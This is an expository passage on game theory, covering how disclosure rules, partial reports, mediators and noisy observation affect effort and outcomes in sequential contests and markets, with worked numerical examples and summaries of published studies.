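In a Tullock contest, longer chains have smaller weights, but they can still affect which disclosure rule produces more total effort. With seven contestants, the rule (3,4) creates 12 direct observations and (1,1,5) creates 11, but (1,1,5) produces more total effort, 0.951 against 0.943, because it also creates five chains of three.

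### Few visible contestants, many hidden ones

The counts do not depend on the order of the groups, so rearranging the groups leaves total effort unchanged. For example, total effort is the same whether nine contestants observe one earlier mover or one contestant observes nine. The order does affect who exerts the effort. In the table, (1,2) and (2,1) both give 0.75, but the highest individual effort is 0.375 under the first rule and 0.281 under the second.

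A designer who can make only a few announcements should spread them evenly to raise total effort. With four contestants and one announcement, the total is 0.854 if the announcement comes after the second contestant and 0.833 if it comes after the first or the third. Without any announcement the total is 0.75, and with all efforts visible it is 0.908.

Disclosing only the first mover's effort can raise total effort as much as adding many contestants. If all $n$ contestants' efforts are hidden, they add up to $(n-1)/n$. Disclosing the first mover's effort raises the total to $(2n-3)/(2n-2)$, which is what $2n-2$ contestants would exert if their efforts were hidden. An organiser with ten contestants can therefore get as much extra effort by disclosing the first move as by recruiting eight more people.

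Full disclosure has a much larger effect. Five contestants with visible efforts exert 0.9587 in total, slightly more than 24 with hidden efforts, and Hinnosaar calculated that 14 with visible efforts exert more in total than 16,000 with hidden efforts. In both cases, total effort approaches the value of the prize as the number of contestants $n$ grows, but the gap is $1/n$ when efforts are hidden and roughly $1/2^n$ when they are visible, so each additional contestant cuts the gap about in half under full disclosure.

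The five visible contestants exert efforts of 0.442, 0.258, 0.143, 0.076 and 0.040, from first to last. Their payoffs are proportional to their efforts, so earlier movers earn more. Hinnosaar proved that this holds under every rule that divides three or more contestants into at least two groups. Dixit had shown that a single contestant who commits first does better than the rest, but that contestant had two advantages, moving first and having no rival in the same group. The rule (2,1) separates them, because each of the two early movers has a rival who acts at the same time and still earns more than the last mover.

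Early contestants earn more than later ones, but no more than they would if all efforts were hidden. With five contestants, the first earns 0.019 when all efforts are visible, compared with 0.040 when they are all hidden. Later contestants exert little effort in equilibrium, but they would exert more if the early ones held back, so the early ones can't profit much from their position. In a market, this would look like a few dominant firms with almost no profits. Hinnosaar suggests this as a foundation for contestability theory, in which the threat of entry keeps a concentrated industry competitive.

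The result is also relevant to an old puzzle about rent-seeking. Early writers on the subject expected competitors for a government favour to spend, between them, about as much as the favour was worth. Models with simultaneous moves predict this only for an unrealistically large number of competitors, whereas in a sequential contest five to ten are enough.

### Which designers should hide

A regulator who wants to limit spending on lobbying should hide each lobbyist's spending from its rivals. Suppose five firms compete for a licence worth $10 million. They spend $8 million in total if none of them sees what the others spend, $8.98 million if the regulator publishes one report after the second firm has acted, and $9.59 million if each firm's spending is made public immediately. The firms' combined profit is $2 million with no disclosure and $0.41 million with full disclosure.

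Hinnosaar notes that lobbyists in the United States must report their spending quarterly, while reporting in the European Union is annual and more voluntary. In this model, more frequent reports increase lobbying. But these laws are also meant to let the public see who is trying to influence officials. A regulator could serve that purpose without the extra spending by publishing the figures after the decision, when competitors can no longer respond.

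The organiser of a research prize who wants as much effort as possible should publish every entry as it arrives. An agency that wants more output in a market where firms choose quantities should likewise disclose each firm's choice as it is made, because Hinnosaar's results extend to payoffs of the form $x_i h(X)$, where $h$ falls as the total $X$ rises. Suppose a third grower joined the two who sell crates at a price of 12 minus total output. With all moves hidden, each of the three would bring 3 crates, for a total of 9. With all moves visible, they would bring 6, 3 and 1.5, for a total of 10.5.

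Many designers have goals other than total effort. In *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures*, Hinnosaar (2019) found the disclosure rule that minimises and the one that maximises each of eight quantities.

| Quantity | Rule that minimises it | Rule that maximises it |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Hide all | Show all |
| Contestants' total payoff | Show all | Hide all |
| Lowest effort | Show all | Hide all |
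| Lowest payoff | Show all | Hide all |
| Highest effort | Hide all | One leader, then followers in pairs* |
| Highest payoff | Two leaders together, then one at a time* | Show only the first mover* |
| Gap between highest and lowest effort | Hide all | Show all* |
| Gap between highest and lowest payoff | Hide all | Show only the first mover* |

The eleven entries without an asterisk hold for any payoffs that satisfy the model's conditions. Those with an asterisk hold for Tullock contests with 3 to 12 contestants. In that range, partial disclosure is optimal in only four of the sixteen problems.

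An organizer who cares about the worst-placed contestant should hide earlier efforts. The last contestant always has the lowest effort and the lowest payoff, and every disclosure lowers both. Hiding therefore suits a school that wants every pupil to learn, a firm whose output depends on its weakest employee, and a planner who follows the philosopher John Rawls in judging a society by how its worst-off members fare. A planner who adds up the contestants' payoffs should also hide efforts, because the prize is fixed and the extra effort that disclosure induces reduces the total payoff.

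Partial disclosure helps when the designer wants to maximise the highest individual effort. The designer should always let one contestant lead, because that contestant works harder when all the others can see its effort. Disclosing some followers' efforts to later followers has two opposing effects on the leader. It gives the leader more indirect influence, since some followers now respond to others whom the leader has already discouraged. But it also raises total effort, which lowers the return on everyone's effort. In a Tullock contest with five contestants, the leader's effort is 0.447 when the followers move in pairs, 0.442 when the designer discloses every effort, and 0.438 when the designer discloses only the leader's.

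These differences are small, and the ranking depends on the shape of the payoffs. For three contestants with an exponential $h$, Hinnosaar found that full disclosure gives a slightly higher top effort than showing only the first mover's effort (0.3714 against 0.3698). If $h$ is linear, as it is for the growers, the leader exerts the same effort however the designer arranges the followers. A designer with this goal mainly needs a single visible leader.

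A designer who wants to keep the highest payoff low, perhaps to stop any one firm from profiting too much, should have two contestants move first, at the same time. With three contestants, each of these two leaders earns 0.094, slightly less than the 0.096 that the first mover earns under full disclosure.

### Why secrecy needs enforcement

With three contestants, each earns 0.111 if all efforts are hidden and less if all are visible, so as a group they would choose secrecy. But the first contestant would earn 0.125 by being the only one to disclose their effort. Once that effort is public, the second contestant also gains from disclosing, earning 0.070 instead of 0.063. The first contestant then earns 0.096, less than under complete secrecy.

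Hinnosaar argues that if contestants could choose between public and secret effort, they would make all of it public. A regulator who wants to keep lobbying hidden would therefore also have to stop firms from announcing their own budgets. The organiser of a research prize, by contrast, only needs to give contestants a credible way to publish what they have done.

The model also assumes that contestants cannot choose when to arrive. Suppose instead that three contestants each pick one of two dates, and the organiser publishes the first date's efforts before the second. The payoffs in the table imply that acting early is better whatever the others do. It earns 0.125 instead of 0.111 if the other two wait, 0.094 instead of 0.063 if one of them waits, and 0.111 instead of 0.063 if neither does. All three therefore act on the first date, total effort is 2/3, and the announcement has no effect.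 To get the extra effort from disclosure, the organiser also has to control the order of moves.

### When the assumptions fail

Hinnosaar's theorems assume two conditions. Property 1 requires the functions $f_t$ to behave well enough for the method to find exactly one equilibrium. Property 2 requires every weight $g_k$ to be positive near the equilibrium, so that visible effort discourages later contestants through chains of observation as well as directly. Tullock contests with at least three contestants satisfy both, with the minor exception that the last weight is zero under full disclosure. Markets with linear demand and many other common payoff functions also satisfy both.

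If Property 2 fails, disclosure can lower total effort. Hinnosaar gives an example with four contestants and payoffs $x_i\left(\frac{1-X}{X}\right)^2$, where each unit of effort loses value quickly as the total rises. Total effort is 1/2 when all efforts are hidden, and a single disclosure does not change it. Under the rule (1,2,1), it drops to 1/3. Early contestants hold back because their effort would encourage later ones to exert more. The first exerts 1/27, while the last exerts 1/9 and earns the most. A designer who wanted more effort would hide the moves, but the contestants would want them shown because their combined payoff rises from 0.50 to 1.33.

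Another problem arises when contestants differ in strength, because they may drop out at different points. An early mover may then gain by keeping a particular rival out, and the order of moves affects total effort. Hinnosaar reports that Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2020) used the inverted method to study three unequal contestants.

A simple case shows how a third contestant can change the advice for two. Let the leader value the prize at $v_1$ and two followers, who move together, at $v_2$ and $v_3$, and write $c=1/v_2+1/v_3$. As long as all three stay in the contest, total effort is

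$$\frac{2v_1}{1+cv_1}\ \text{ if the first move is hidden,}\qquad \frac{1+cv_1}{2c}\ \text{ if it is visible.}$$

The visible total is never smaller, because $(1+cv_1)^2\ge 4cv_1$. When the leader is an underdog who values the prize at 40 and the only follower values it at 60, showing the leader's move lowers total effort from 24 to 20. With a second follower who also values the prize at 60, showing the leader's move raises the total from 34.3 to 35. The followers now compete with each other as well as with the leader, and their combined effort is high enough that extra effort from the leader discourages them.

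Some designers care about who wins. Gao, Lu and Wang (2025) analysed Tullock contests between two unequal players, varying how strongly extra effort affects the chance of winning. They found that the stronger player always has a better chance when moving first, and that simultaneous moves sometimes give the weaker player the best chance. In the contest with values of 60 and 40, for instance, the weaker player's chance is best when the first move is hidden, so a designer who wanted that player to win would hide it.

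Hinnosaar has also extended the method to networks, in which each contestant sees only the efforts of those they are linked to. The counts of information are then related to measures of centrality, which score how well connected a member of the network is.

Later movers, rather than earlier ones, have the advantage in all-pay contests where contestants' abilities are private. In *Contests with Sequential Entry and Incomplete Information*, Deng, Fu and colleagues studied contests in which the highest effort always wins and each unit of effort is less burdensome for an abler contestant. They proved that later movers expect higher payoffs however the contestants are divided into groups. If contestants choose their own dates, they all choose the last one.

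Disclosure can reduce total effort to zero. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize worth 1, and an effort of $b$ lowers the payoff of a contestant with ability $a$ by $b/a$. Each ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and ties go to the later mover. If efforts are hidden, a contestant with ability $a$ exerts $a^2/2$, and expected total effort is 1/3. If the second contestant sees the first one's effort $b$, she will match it whenever her ability is at least $b$. The first contestant then wins with probability $b$, but his effort lowers his payoff by $b/a$, which is more than $b$. So he exerts no effort, and she wins without exerting any either.

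The assumed spread of abilities makes that outcome extreme. If low abilities are more common, so that the chance of an ability below $a$ is $\sqrt a$, hiding the first move still about doubles expected total effort, from 0.08 to 0.17. Private information alone does not reverse Hinnosaar's advice, since Ludwig's two-player Tullock contest with private values of 60 or 40 produced more effort when the first move was visible. Before publishing entries, an organiser should therefore ask whether a slightly better entry wins for certain or only becomes more likely to win.

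### Three-player contests in the laboratory

In *Contests with sequential moves*, Nelson and Ryvkin (2025) tested Hinnosaar's two main predictions with 333 students at Florida State University. The students competed in groups of three for a prize of 240 points, over 25 rounds with changing opponents but fixed positions. Each session used one of the four possible disclosure rules. The paper's 2024 version lists the average total effort.

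| | (3) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted total | 160 | 180 | 180 | 189 |
| Observed, all rounds | 255 | 231 | 220 | 206 |
| Observed, last five rounds | 240 | 210 | 197 | 182 |

Total effort fell as the number of announcements rose, the opposite of the prediction. The differences between neighbouring rules were not statistically significant individually, but the downward trend across all four rules was significant in the last five rounds ($p=0.011$), when the students had the most experience.

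The earlier-mover advantage also largely failed to appear. With all efforts visible, the theory predicts that the first, second and third movers will spend 86, 63 and 40 points. In the last five rounds, they spent 60, 53 and 69.

People in contest experiments usually spend more than theory predicts, and Nelson and Ryvkin suggest that participants enjoy winning. Spending in the hidden contest is about what theory would predict if winning were worth 120 points on top of the prize. But enjoyment of winning can't explain the reversal, because it acts like a larger prize, which should raise effort under every disclosure rule and leave the ranking of the rules unchanged.

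The reversal seems to come from how later movers responded. The theoretical prediction depends on later movers backing down after seeing a large early effort, but they tended to match it, perhaps because they disliked ending up behind or wanted to punish aggression, and the first movers learned to spend less. Nelson and Ryvkin estimated that the best choice for first movers under (1,2), given the responses they faced, was about 72 points. These first movers spent 80 in the last five rounds, so they do not seem to have misjudged their followers.

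Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista, in *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, also found that subjects in two-player sequential contests followed rules of thumb more closely than they followed the theory. On the evidence so far, an organiser has little reason to expect that publishing entries one by one will raise effort, and a regulator cannot count on secrecy to reduce lobbying.

Followers also retaliated in the market experiments of Huck, Müller and Normann, which Nelson and Ryvkin cite for comparison, but total output was still higher when the first firm's quantity was visible. The experimental evidence that showing early moves increases output in a market is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases effort in a contest.

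## Telling the follower only part of what the leader did

Most of the disclosure rules discussed so far show a player's action exactly or not at all. A designer can also report it roughly. For example, a regulator could announce only that a firm's new plant is above a certain size. A rough report can push the leader's action beyond where either hiding it or showing it exactly would put it.

### Cells and credible beliefs

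A partition puts each of the leader's possible actions into exactly one cell. After he acts, the follower learns which cell his action is in and then chooses her own. Full disclosure gives every action its own cell, and full hiding puts all the actions in one cell.

A follower who learns only the cell still has to work out which action in it he took. Suppose she believes he took action $b$. She chooses her best response $R(b)$, and if she is right, he earns $U(b)=u(b,R(b))$, just as he would if $b$ were visible. But any other action in the cell would lead to the same report, and so to the same response from her. Her belief is credible only if he can't gain by switching to one of those actions:

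$$u(b,R(b))\ \ge\ u(x,R(b))\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the cell.}$$

Bizzotto and colleagues apply this condition to every cell, including those the follower doesn't expect the leader to choose. So even after a surprising report, she assumes that he chose sensibly within the cell. The leader compares the credible actions across cells and picks the one with the highest $U$. The outcomes are the same as in a game where he first commits publicly to a cell and both players then act simultaneously, so a partial report gives him a limited power to commit.

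### A threshold that raises output beyond both extremes

In the duopoly with falling marginal costs, total output $Q$ sells at a price of $4-Q$, and producing $q$ costs $3q-0.4q^2$. The leader's profit is

$$u(x,y)=x-xy-0.6x^2.$$

If the leader produces $x \le 1$, the follower's best response is to produce $\tfrac56(1-x)$. If he produces more than 1, her best response is to produce nothing. As before, both firms produce 5/11 when the leader's output is hidden, but when it is visible, he produces 1 and she produces nothing.

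Now suppose a regulator tells the follower only whether the leader produced at least 3/2. If he did, the follower stays out, whatever the exact amount. Without a competitor, the leader would like to produce only 5/6, so his best choice at or above 3/2 is 3/2 itself, which earns him 0.15.

If the answer is no, she can't believe that he produced 1. If she did, she would produce nothing, and he would do better by producing 5/6, which leads to the same report. If she expected 5/6, she would produce 5/36, and he would want to produce even less. The only output he would want to produce if she expected it is 5/11, which earns him 0.124. So he produces 3/2, which is 50% more than under full disclosure and more than three times as much as when his output is hidden.

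Under full disclosure, the leader can commit to the output that suits him best, and he earns 0.40 by producing 1. With the threshold, he can keep the follower out only by producing far more than he would like. He does so because he would otherwise have to compete with her on equal terms.

A threshold of 1 would lead to the same outcome as full disclosure, so a yes-or-no report can be enough for the full commitment effect. Thresholds above 1 also work, up to about 1.53, where $U$ falls to 0.124. Above that, the leader prefers to produce 5/11.

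### How far interval reports can go

The threshold splits the leader's actions into two intervals. Bizzotto and colleagues show that, in any interval, an action the follower can credibly believe he took is either one he would take in a hidden equilibrium or an endpoint of the interval. If he would like to do slightly less than she believes, that action must be the smallest in the interval, and if he would like to do slightly more, it must be the largest.

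If the hidden game has only one equilibrium, in which the leader takes action $x^H$, interval reports can't leave him worse off than hiding his action would. Whenever the follower believes he took a different action, he wants to deviate from it toward $x^H$. No other action in the cell containing $x^H$ is therefore credible, so he can always earn his hidden payoff by choosing $x^H$. He also can't earn more than under full disclosure, because in any equilibrium she best-responds to what he actually does, and full disclosure already lets him choose the action with the highest $U$.

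Between these bounds, the designer can induce any action that gives the leader at least his hidden payoff, and needs to report only which side of a single threshold the action falls on. For the two growers, $U(x)=x(12-x)/2$, which equals the hidden profit of 16 at both 4 and 8 crates. If the designer reports only whether the leader brought at least 8, he brings 8 and the follower brings 2. A threshold of exactly 8 leaves the leader indifferent between meeting it and falling short, so a careful designer would set it slightly lower.

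The same calculation works for the earlier price and contest examples. The contestants again value the prize at 60 and 40.

| Example | Hidden | Visible | Most extreme threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growers: total crates | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Contest, favourite first: total effort | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| Contest, underdog first: total effort | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| Two shops: leader's price | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.762 |

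In each row, the threshold doubles the effect of full disclosure because $U$ is symmetric around its peak (in the contests, when effort is measured by its square root). The leader will therefore go as far past his favourite action as the hidden action falls short of it.

An organiser who wants effort should therefore announce only whether the favourite has exerted at least 32.4 when the favourite moves first. The underdog then adds just 3.6. If the underdog moves first and a government wants to limit lobbying, it should announce only whether the underdog has spent more than about 4.3. The underdog spends no more than that, because a report of higher spending would lead to the same outcome as hiding its spending entirely.

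If the hidden game has several equilibria, interval reports guarantee the leader only the lowest of his equilibrium payoffs in that game, and there may be some actions that no interval report can lead him to take. For example, if marginal cost in the duopoly falls by 1.2 rather than 0.8 with each unit produced, the leader produces 0, 5/9 or 5/4 in the three hidden equilibria. No interval report can make him produce an amount between 5/9 and 5/4, even though he would earn more from such an amount than from producing nothing.

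### Cells with gaps

A designer can also put separate ranges of actions in the same cell. In the original duopoly, suppose the regulator reports only whether the leader's output was above 1/8 but no higher than 1/3. If the answer is yes, the follower believes the leader produced 1/3, and the leader earns 0.081.

If the answer is "no", she may believe he produced 1/8 and respond with 0.73. He would then prefer to produce about 0.23, but that amount would lead to a "yes". Her belief is credible because 1/8 is his best output among those that lead to a "no", slightly better than anything above 1/3, but it would earn him only 0.024. If he produced 5/11, as he would in the hidden market, she would hear "no" and respond with 0.73, leaving him with a small loss. So he produces 1/3 and earns less than the 0.124 he would get if the regulator reported nothing.

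The harshest threat is that she believes he produced nothing and responds with 5/6. Against that response, any positive output below 5/18 would be profitable for him, so the threat is credible only if the cell containing zero excludes those outputs. Therefore, 5/18 is the lowest output any partition can induce.

Gaps don't always let the designer push the leader below his hidden payoff. Bizzotto and colleagues study games with one hidden equilibrium, in which the players' actions either both help or both harm the other player, and are either strategic substitutes for both or complements for both. They prove that some partition can push the leader below his hidden payoff if the product of the slopes of the two best responses at the hidden equilibrium exceeds 1/2. In this duopoly the product is $(5/6)^2\approx 0.69$. For the growers it is 1/4, and no partition can leave the leader with less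 than 16.

More detailed reports can therefore hurt the leader, since the report with a gap gives the follower more information than silence does. If the game with hidden moves has several equilibria, this can happen even when every report is an interval. Suppose two firms choose sites on a line from 0 to 1. They want to be close to each other and slightly prefer the middle, but both building at 0 or both at 1 would also be an equilibrium if the leader's site were hidden. If a mediator reports only whether the leader built at 0, at 1 or somewhere between, both firms build in the middle. If the mediator also gives the exact site whenever it is very close to an end, the bad outcomes at 0 and 1 become equilibria again. This is because the sites still reported only as "somewhere between" now form an interval that includes its endpoints, and the follower can credibly believe that the leader built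 at one of them.

### The best report for each goal

The next table compares five reports in the duopoly with falling costs. The last two are the best possible for the follower and for consumers.

| Report | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.413 | 0.661 |
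| Exact output | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Whether at least 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.150 | 0 | 1.125 | 1.275 |
| Follower's best | 0.278 | 0.602 | 0.064 | 0.217 | 0.387 | 0.669 |
| Consumers' best | 1.600 | 0 | 0.064 | 0 | 1.279 | 1.344 |

The leader always prefers full disclosure. The follower wants him to produce as little as possible, so in most of the markets that Bizzotto and colleagues study, she does best when his output is hidden. But when returns to scale are fairly high, as they are here, she does better with a report that has a gap.

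Consumers want the leader to produce as much as possible, so the best report for them sets a threshold as high as he will accept. In this duopoly, it also includes a gap, which lowers what he can earn by refusing, so he accepts a threshold of 1.6 instead of 1.53. The same report maximises total welfare, because total profit usually changes less with his output than consumer surplus does.

Producers in these markets can always maximize their total profit without a partial report. If the products are identical and marginal cost falls by less than about 0.48 per unit, producers as a group earn most when the leader's output is hidden. If it falls by between 0.48 and 1, as in the table, they earn most under full disclosure. If it falls by more than 1, they again earn most when the leader's output is hidden, because the hidden game then has an equilibrium in which one firm acts as a monopolist.

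These results change some of the earlier advice. A consumer agency in the growers' market should report only whether the leader brought at least 8 crates, rather than the exact number. This raises buyers' surplus from 40.5 to 50 and the sum of everyone's gains from 67.5 to 70, but lowers the follower's profit from 9 to 4. In the price example, a trade association should report only whether the first shop charged at least 0.76, which raises the shops' combined profit from 0.907 to 0.921.

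### Private recommendations and a secret order of moves

So far, the leader has known exactly what the follower would learn from each action, and both players have known who moves first. A mediator who talks to the players separately can keep them uncertain about both facts.

Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, keep the order of moves fixed and characterise every outcome that a designer can reach by giving players extra information. They imagine a mediator who knows everything that has happened and privately recommends an action to each player whose turn it is. The designer can reach an outcome if players want to follow the recommendations that lead to it. The mediator needs no other messages, because telling players more than what to do only gives them more opportunities to gain by disobeying.

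Their two-player example fits a supplier who does good or poor work and a buyer who then places a large or small order. Each cell gives the supplier's payoff, then the buyer's. The supplier's 0 could be any number below 1 without changing the results.

| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| **Good work** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Poor work** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the buyer can't see the supplier's work, the supplier does it poorly, the buyer places a small order, and each gets 1. If the buyer can see it, the supplier does good work, the buyer places a large order, and each gets 2. Because the supplier has only two possible actions, there is no partition between full disclosure and none.

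A mediator can raise the supplier's payoff to 2.5. The mediator tosses a coin to decide whether to tell the supplier, privately, to do good or poor work, and recommends a large order to the buyer only if the supplier obeyed. A buyer who hears "large" thinks the work is equally likely to be good or poor, so a large order is worth 1 on average, the same as a small one, and the buyer is willing to place it. A supplier told to do poor work gets 3. A supplier told to do good work gets 2 by obeying and only 1 by disobeying, because the mediator would then recommend a small order.

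The supplier cannot get more than 2.5, whatever the buyer is told. The buyer can always secure 1 by placing a small order, and 2.5 is the most the supplier can get if the buyer gets at least 1. If the buyer moved first, the mediator would make no difference, because the supplier would do poor work whatever the buyer ordered and each would get 1.

Doval and Ely also let the designer choose the order of moves. They take the players' payoffs as given and characterise all outcomes that can arise in equilibrium under some timing and information structure. They call such an outcome a coordinated equilibrium, a name Salcedo had used earlier.

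The *Supplement to "Sequential Information Design"* (Doval and Ely, 2020) uses a prisoner's dilemma to show what keeping the order of moves secret can add. The two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other loses 10. No public disclosure rule leads to cooperation. The second player gains by defecting whatever the first one did, so the first has nothing to gain by cooperating either.

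Suppose instead that a mediator secretly picks player 1 to go first with probability $p$, and player 2 otherwise. The mediator privately tells the first player to cooperate. If that player obeys, the mediator gives the second player the same instruction, and if not, tells the second player to defect. A player who hears "cooperate" doesn't know whether the other has already acted. Defecting costs 5 if the player is first, because the other then defects too, and it gains 5 if the player is second. The two players therefore obey only if

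$$5p\ge 5(1-p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 5(1-p)\ge 5p .$$

Both conditions hold only at $p=1/2$, so the mediator has to use a fair coin. If a lone defector got 8 instead of 10, any $p$ between 3/8 and 5/8 would work. If a lone defector got more than 10, no order would make both players cooperate for certain. Hiding players' positions in a queue can support contributions to shared projects for a similar reason.

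Doval and Ely limit what the designer may do. Players can't delegate their choices, they always know which action they are taking, and they can't narrow their options before making a final choice. Without the first limit, player 1 could commit to copying player 2. Player 2 would then choose between 5 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, so cooperation would be easy to achieve whatever the payoff to a lone defector.

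Assuming a fixed order suits other problems better. Makris and Renou mention central banks' lending auctions, where the rules are public but outsiders don't know what the bidders have learned about one another. Their method gives an analyst every outcome consistent with the rules. Unlike Doval and Ely's, it also allows players' actions to change the underlying facts over time, as when a firm builds up stock.

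### When players settle on another equilibrium

These results count an outcome as achievable if it is an equilibrium of the game, even if there are others. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) describes this as classical information design's optimistic assumption that players coordinate on whichever equilibrium the designer prefers.

The threshold of 3/2 in the duopoly doesn't rely on this assumption, because it leads to only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Reports with gaps do rely on it, because a follower who hears that output was not between 1/8 and 1/3 can just as credibly believe that the leader produced 5/11, and if she believes this, he produces that amount. A consumer agency should consider this before adding a gap to its threshold. The gap raises consumer surplus from 1.17 to 1.28 if the players settle on the equilibrium the agency wants,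 but surplus drops to 0.41 if they settle on the other one.

She has good reason to believe 5/11, because a leader who gives up a certain profit of 0.081 presumably doesn't plan to earn 0.024. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. Bizzotto and colleagues found that it rules out some, but not all, of the equilibria in which the leader earns less than his hidden payoff.

Secret recommendations can fail too, because both players ignoring the mediator is also an equilibrium in the supplier's game. It leads to poor work, small orders and a payoff of 1 each. Full disclosure has only one subgame-perfect outcome, which gives the supplier 2, so a designer who wants to help the supplier has to weigh a secure 2 against a possible 2.5. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but a public rule would lead to mutual defection anyway.

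Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) study a more cautious designer, who assumes that players with complementary actions will settle on the equilibrium with the least of the action the designer wants. They require a condition they call sequential obedience. The designer puts the players in an order, possibly at random, and each player must want to take the action even when expecting only those earlier in the order to take it. This is stricter than requiring each player to want to obey if everyone else does.

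For example, suppose joining a project pays 2 if another person also joins and loses 1 otherwise. With two people in random order, someone told to join expects an average of 0.5 and passes the test. If joining alone loses 3 instead, the average is −0.5 and they fail, although both joining is still an equilibrium. *Robust Information Design* concludes that a designer may have to give recommendations one after another so that cooperation can build up.

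### When players refuse to look

A player may also prefer not to receive the designer's information. Taneva and Wiseman (2022), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, let players publicly refuse to look at their messages before the game begins. The designer must then also ensure that each player does at least as well by looking as by refusing.

In one of their examples, an agency needs one of two internet systems and publishes a report that reveals which one. A small company can invest in one of the systems before bidding against a large company. If both companies read the report, the small one invests in the right system, the large one bids low to compete, and the small one gets a payoff of 1. If the small company visibly refuses to read the report, investing blindly isn't worthwhile, so the large company can bid high. The small company then gets 2, and the agency's payoff falls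 from 1 to 0.

The small company's refusal to read the report has to be public and irrevocable. If the small company could still read the report secretly, it would, and the large company would expect that. The objection is separate from the problem of multiple equilibria, because refusing can benefit the small company even when every version of the game has only one equilibrium.

Taneva and Wiseman study messages about facts rather than earlier moves, but they point to older work, going back to Schelling, on players who gain by refusing to observe a rival's move. The second grower would also gain by refusing. She earns 9 if she sees the leader's exact output, 4 if she learns only whether he brought at least 8 crates, and 16 if he knows she will learn nothing. A consumer agency therefore needs a report she can't avoid, such as a notice at the market entrance. The second shop in the price example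 would choose to look, because it earns more when the first price is visible.

Sometimes the designer only has to make a small adjustment. In another of Taneva and Wiseman's examples, two firms want to invest in the same project, and only one of two projects can succeed. A designer who wants them to fail recommends the wrong project to both 60% of the time. They follow the advice anyway, because investing in the right project is worth 1.5 to each if they do it together and 1 to a firm that does it alone. Obeying earns each firm 0.60 on average. But if one firm publicly ignores the advice and picks at random, the other picks the project that wasn't recommended, because the recommendation is usually wrong. The firm that ignored the advice then earns 0.65 on average. To keep both firms looking at the advice, the designer has to reduce the share of bad recommendations to 57%.

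The option to refuse also affects messages that depend on earlier choices. In Makris and Renou's setting, a designer never loses by being able to send messages step by step. Taneva and Wiseman show that this ability can hurt the designer when players may refuse to look at messages. Players who get all their instructions in one message decide only once whether to look, but players who get some of them later must be willing to look at each new message. In the supplier's game, the buyer gets 1 on average from following the mediator and can get the same by refusing to listen. To make the buyer strictly prefer listening, the mediator would have to recommend good work slightly more than half the time, and the supplier would get slightly less than 2.5.

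## When hiding or showing is imperfect: noise, costly looking and leaks

The disclosure rules discussed so far work exactly as announced. In practice, reports contain mistakes, reading them takes time or money, and hidden moves leak. According to one well-known result, even a tiny mistake can cancel the whole effect of showing a move.

### A report that is right 99% of the time

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that a leader loses the advantage of moving first if the follower observes his move with even slight noise. The following game shows why. Each player chooses S or C, named after the Stackelberg and Cournot outcomes, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

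| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the designer hides the leader's move, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does, so she also plays C and each gets 4. If the follower sees his move exactly, her best response is to copy it. He then gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so he plays S.

Now suppose she receives a report that names the wrong action 1% of the time. If she believed every report, he would still play S, which would earn him 4.98 on average, compared with 4.02 from C. But if she is sure he will play S, she will treat any report of C as a mistake and still play S, because that earns her 2 instead of 1. Since she then plays S whatever the report says, he can switch to C and get 6.

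The leader therefore never plays S in a pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one without randomised choices. In the only such equilibrium, he plays C, the follower dismisses any report of S as a mistake, and each gets 4. The same reasoning applies even when the report is right 99.9999% of the time.

The result holds in any game with one leader and one follower if the follower has a single best response to each of the leader's actions and every report is possible after every action. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) explains that in a pure-strategy equilibrium the follower already knows what the leader did, so she learns nothing from the report. The partial reports in the previous section avoid this problem because they are coarse but never wrong.

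### A leader who is slightly unpredictable

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. They showed that when the noise is small, the noisy game always has such an equilibrium with an outcome close to the one reached when the earlier move is fully visible.

To find it, let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the report is wrong, and suppose the leader plays S with probability $p$. The follower plays S after a report of S. A report of C can arise in two ways. Either he played S and the report is wrong, which has probability $p\varepsilon$, or he played C and the report is right, which has probability $(1-p)(1-\varepsilon)$. Matching his action is worth 1 to her in both cases, so she is indifferent when the two are equally likely. This requires

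$$p=1-\varepsilon .$$

After a report of C, she plays S with some probability $q$ that leaves him indifferent too. He gets 2 more whenever she plays S, so

$$3+2\,[(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon q]=4+2\,[\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q],\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}.$$

When the report is right 99% of the time, he plays S 99% of the time, and she responds to a report of C by playing S 49% of the time. Both play S in about 98.5% of games. His expected payoff is 4.99 and hers is 2.01, almost the same as the 5 and 2 they would get if she saw his move exactly. Because he occasionally plays C, a report of C might be true, so she has a reason to pay attention to it.

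The game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the hidden outcome. In it, he plays S only 1% of the time, she answers a report of S with S about half the time, and he gets 4.01. Both mixed equilibria disappear if the report is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose among equilibria selects the one close to the visible outcome.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that when a game with many players has a small amount of noise, it has an equilibrium outcome close to at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the visible game, unless payoffs happen to coincide in special ways.

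### How people respond to noisy reports

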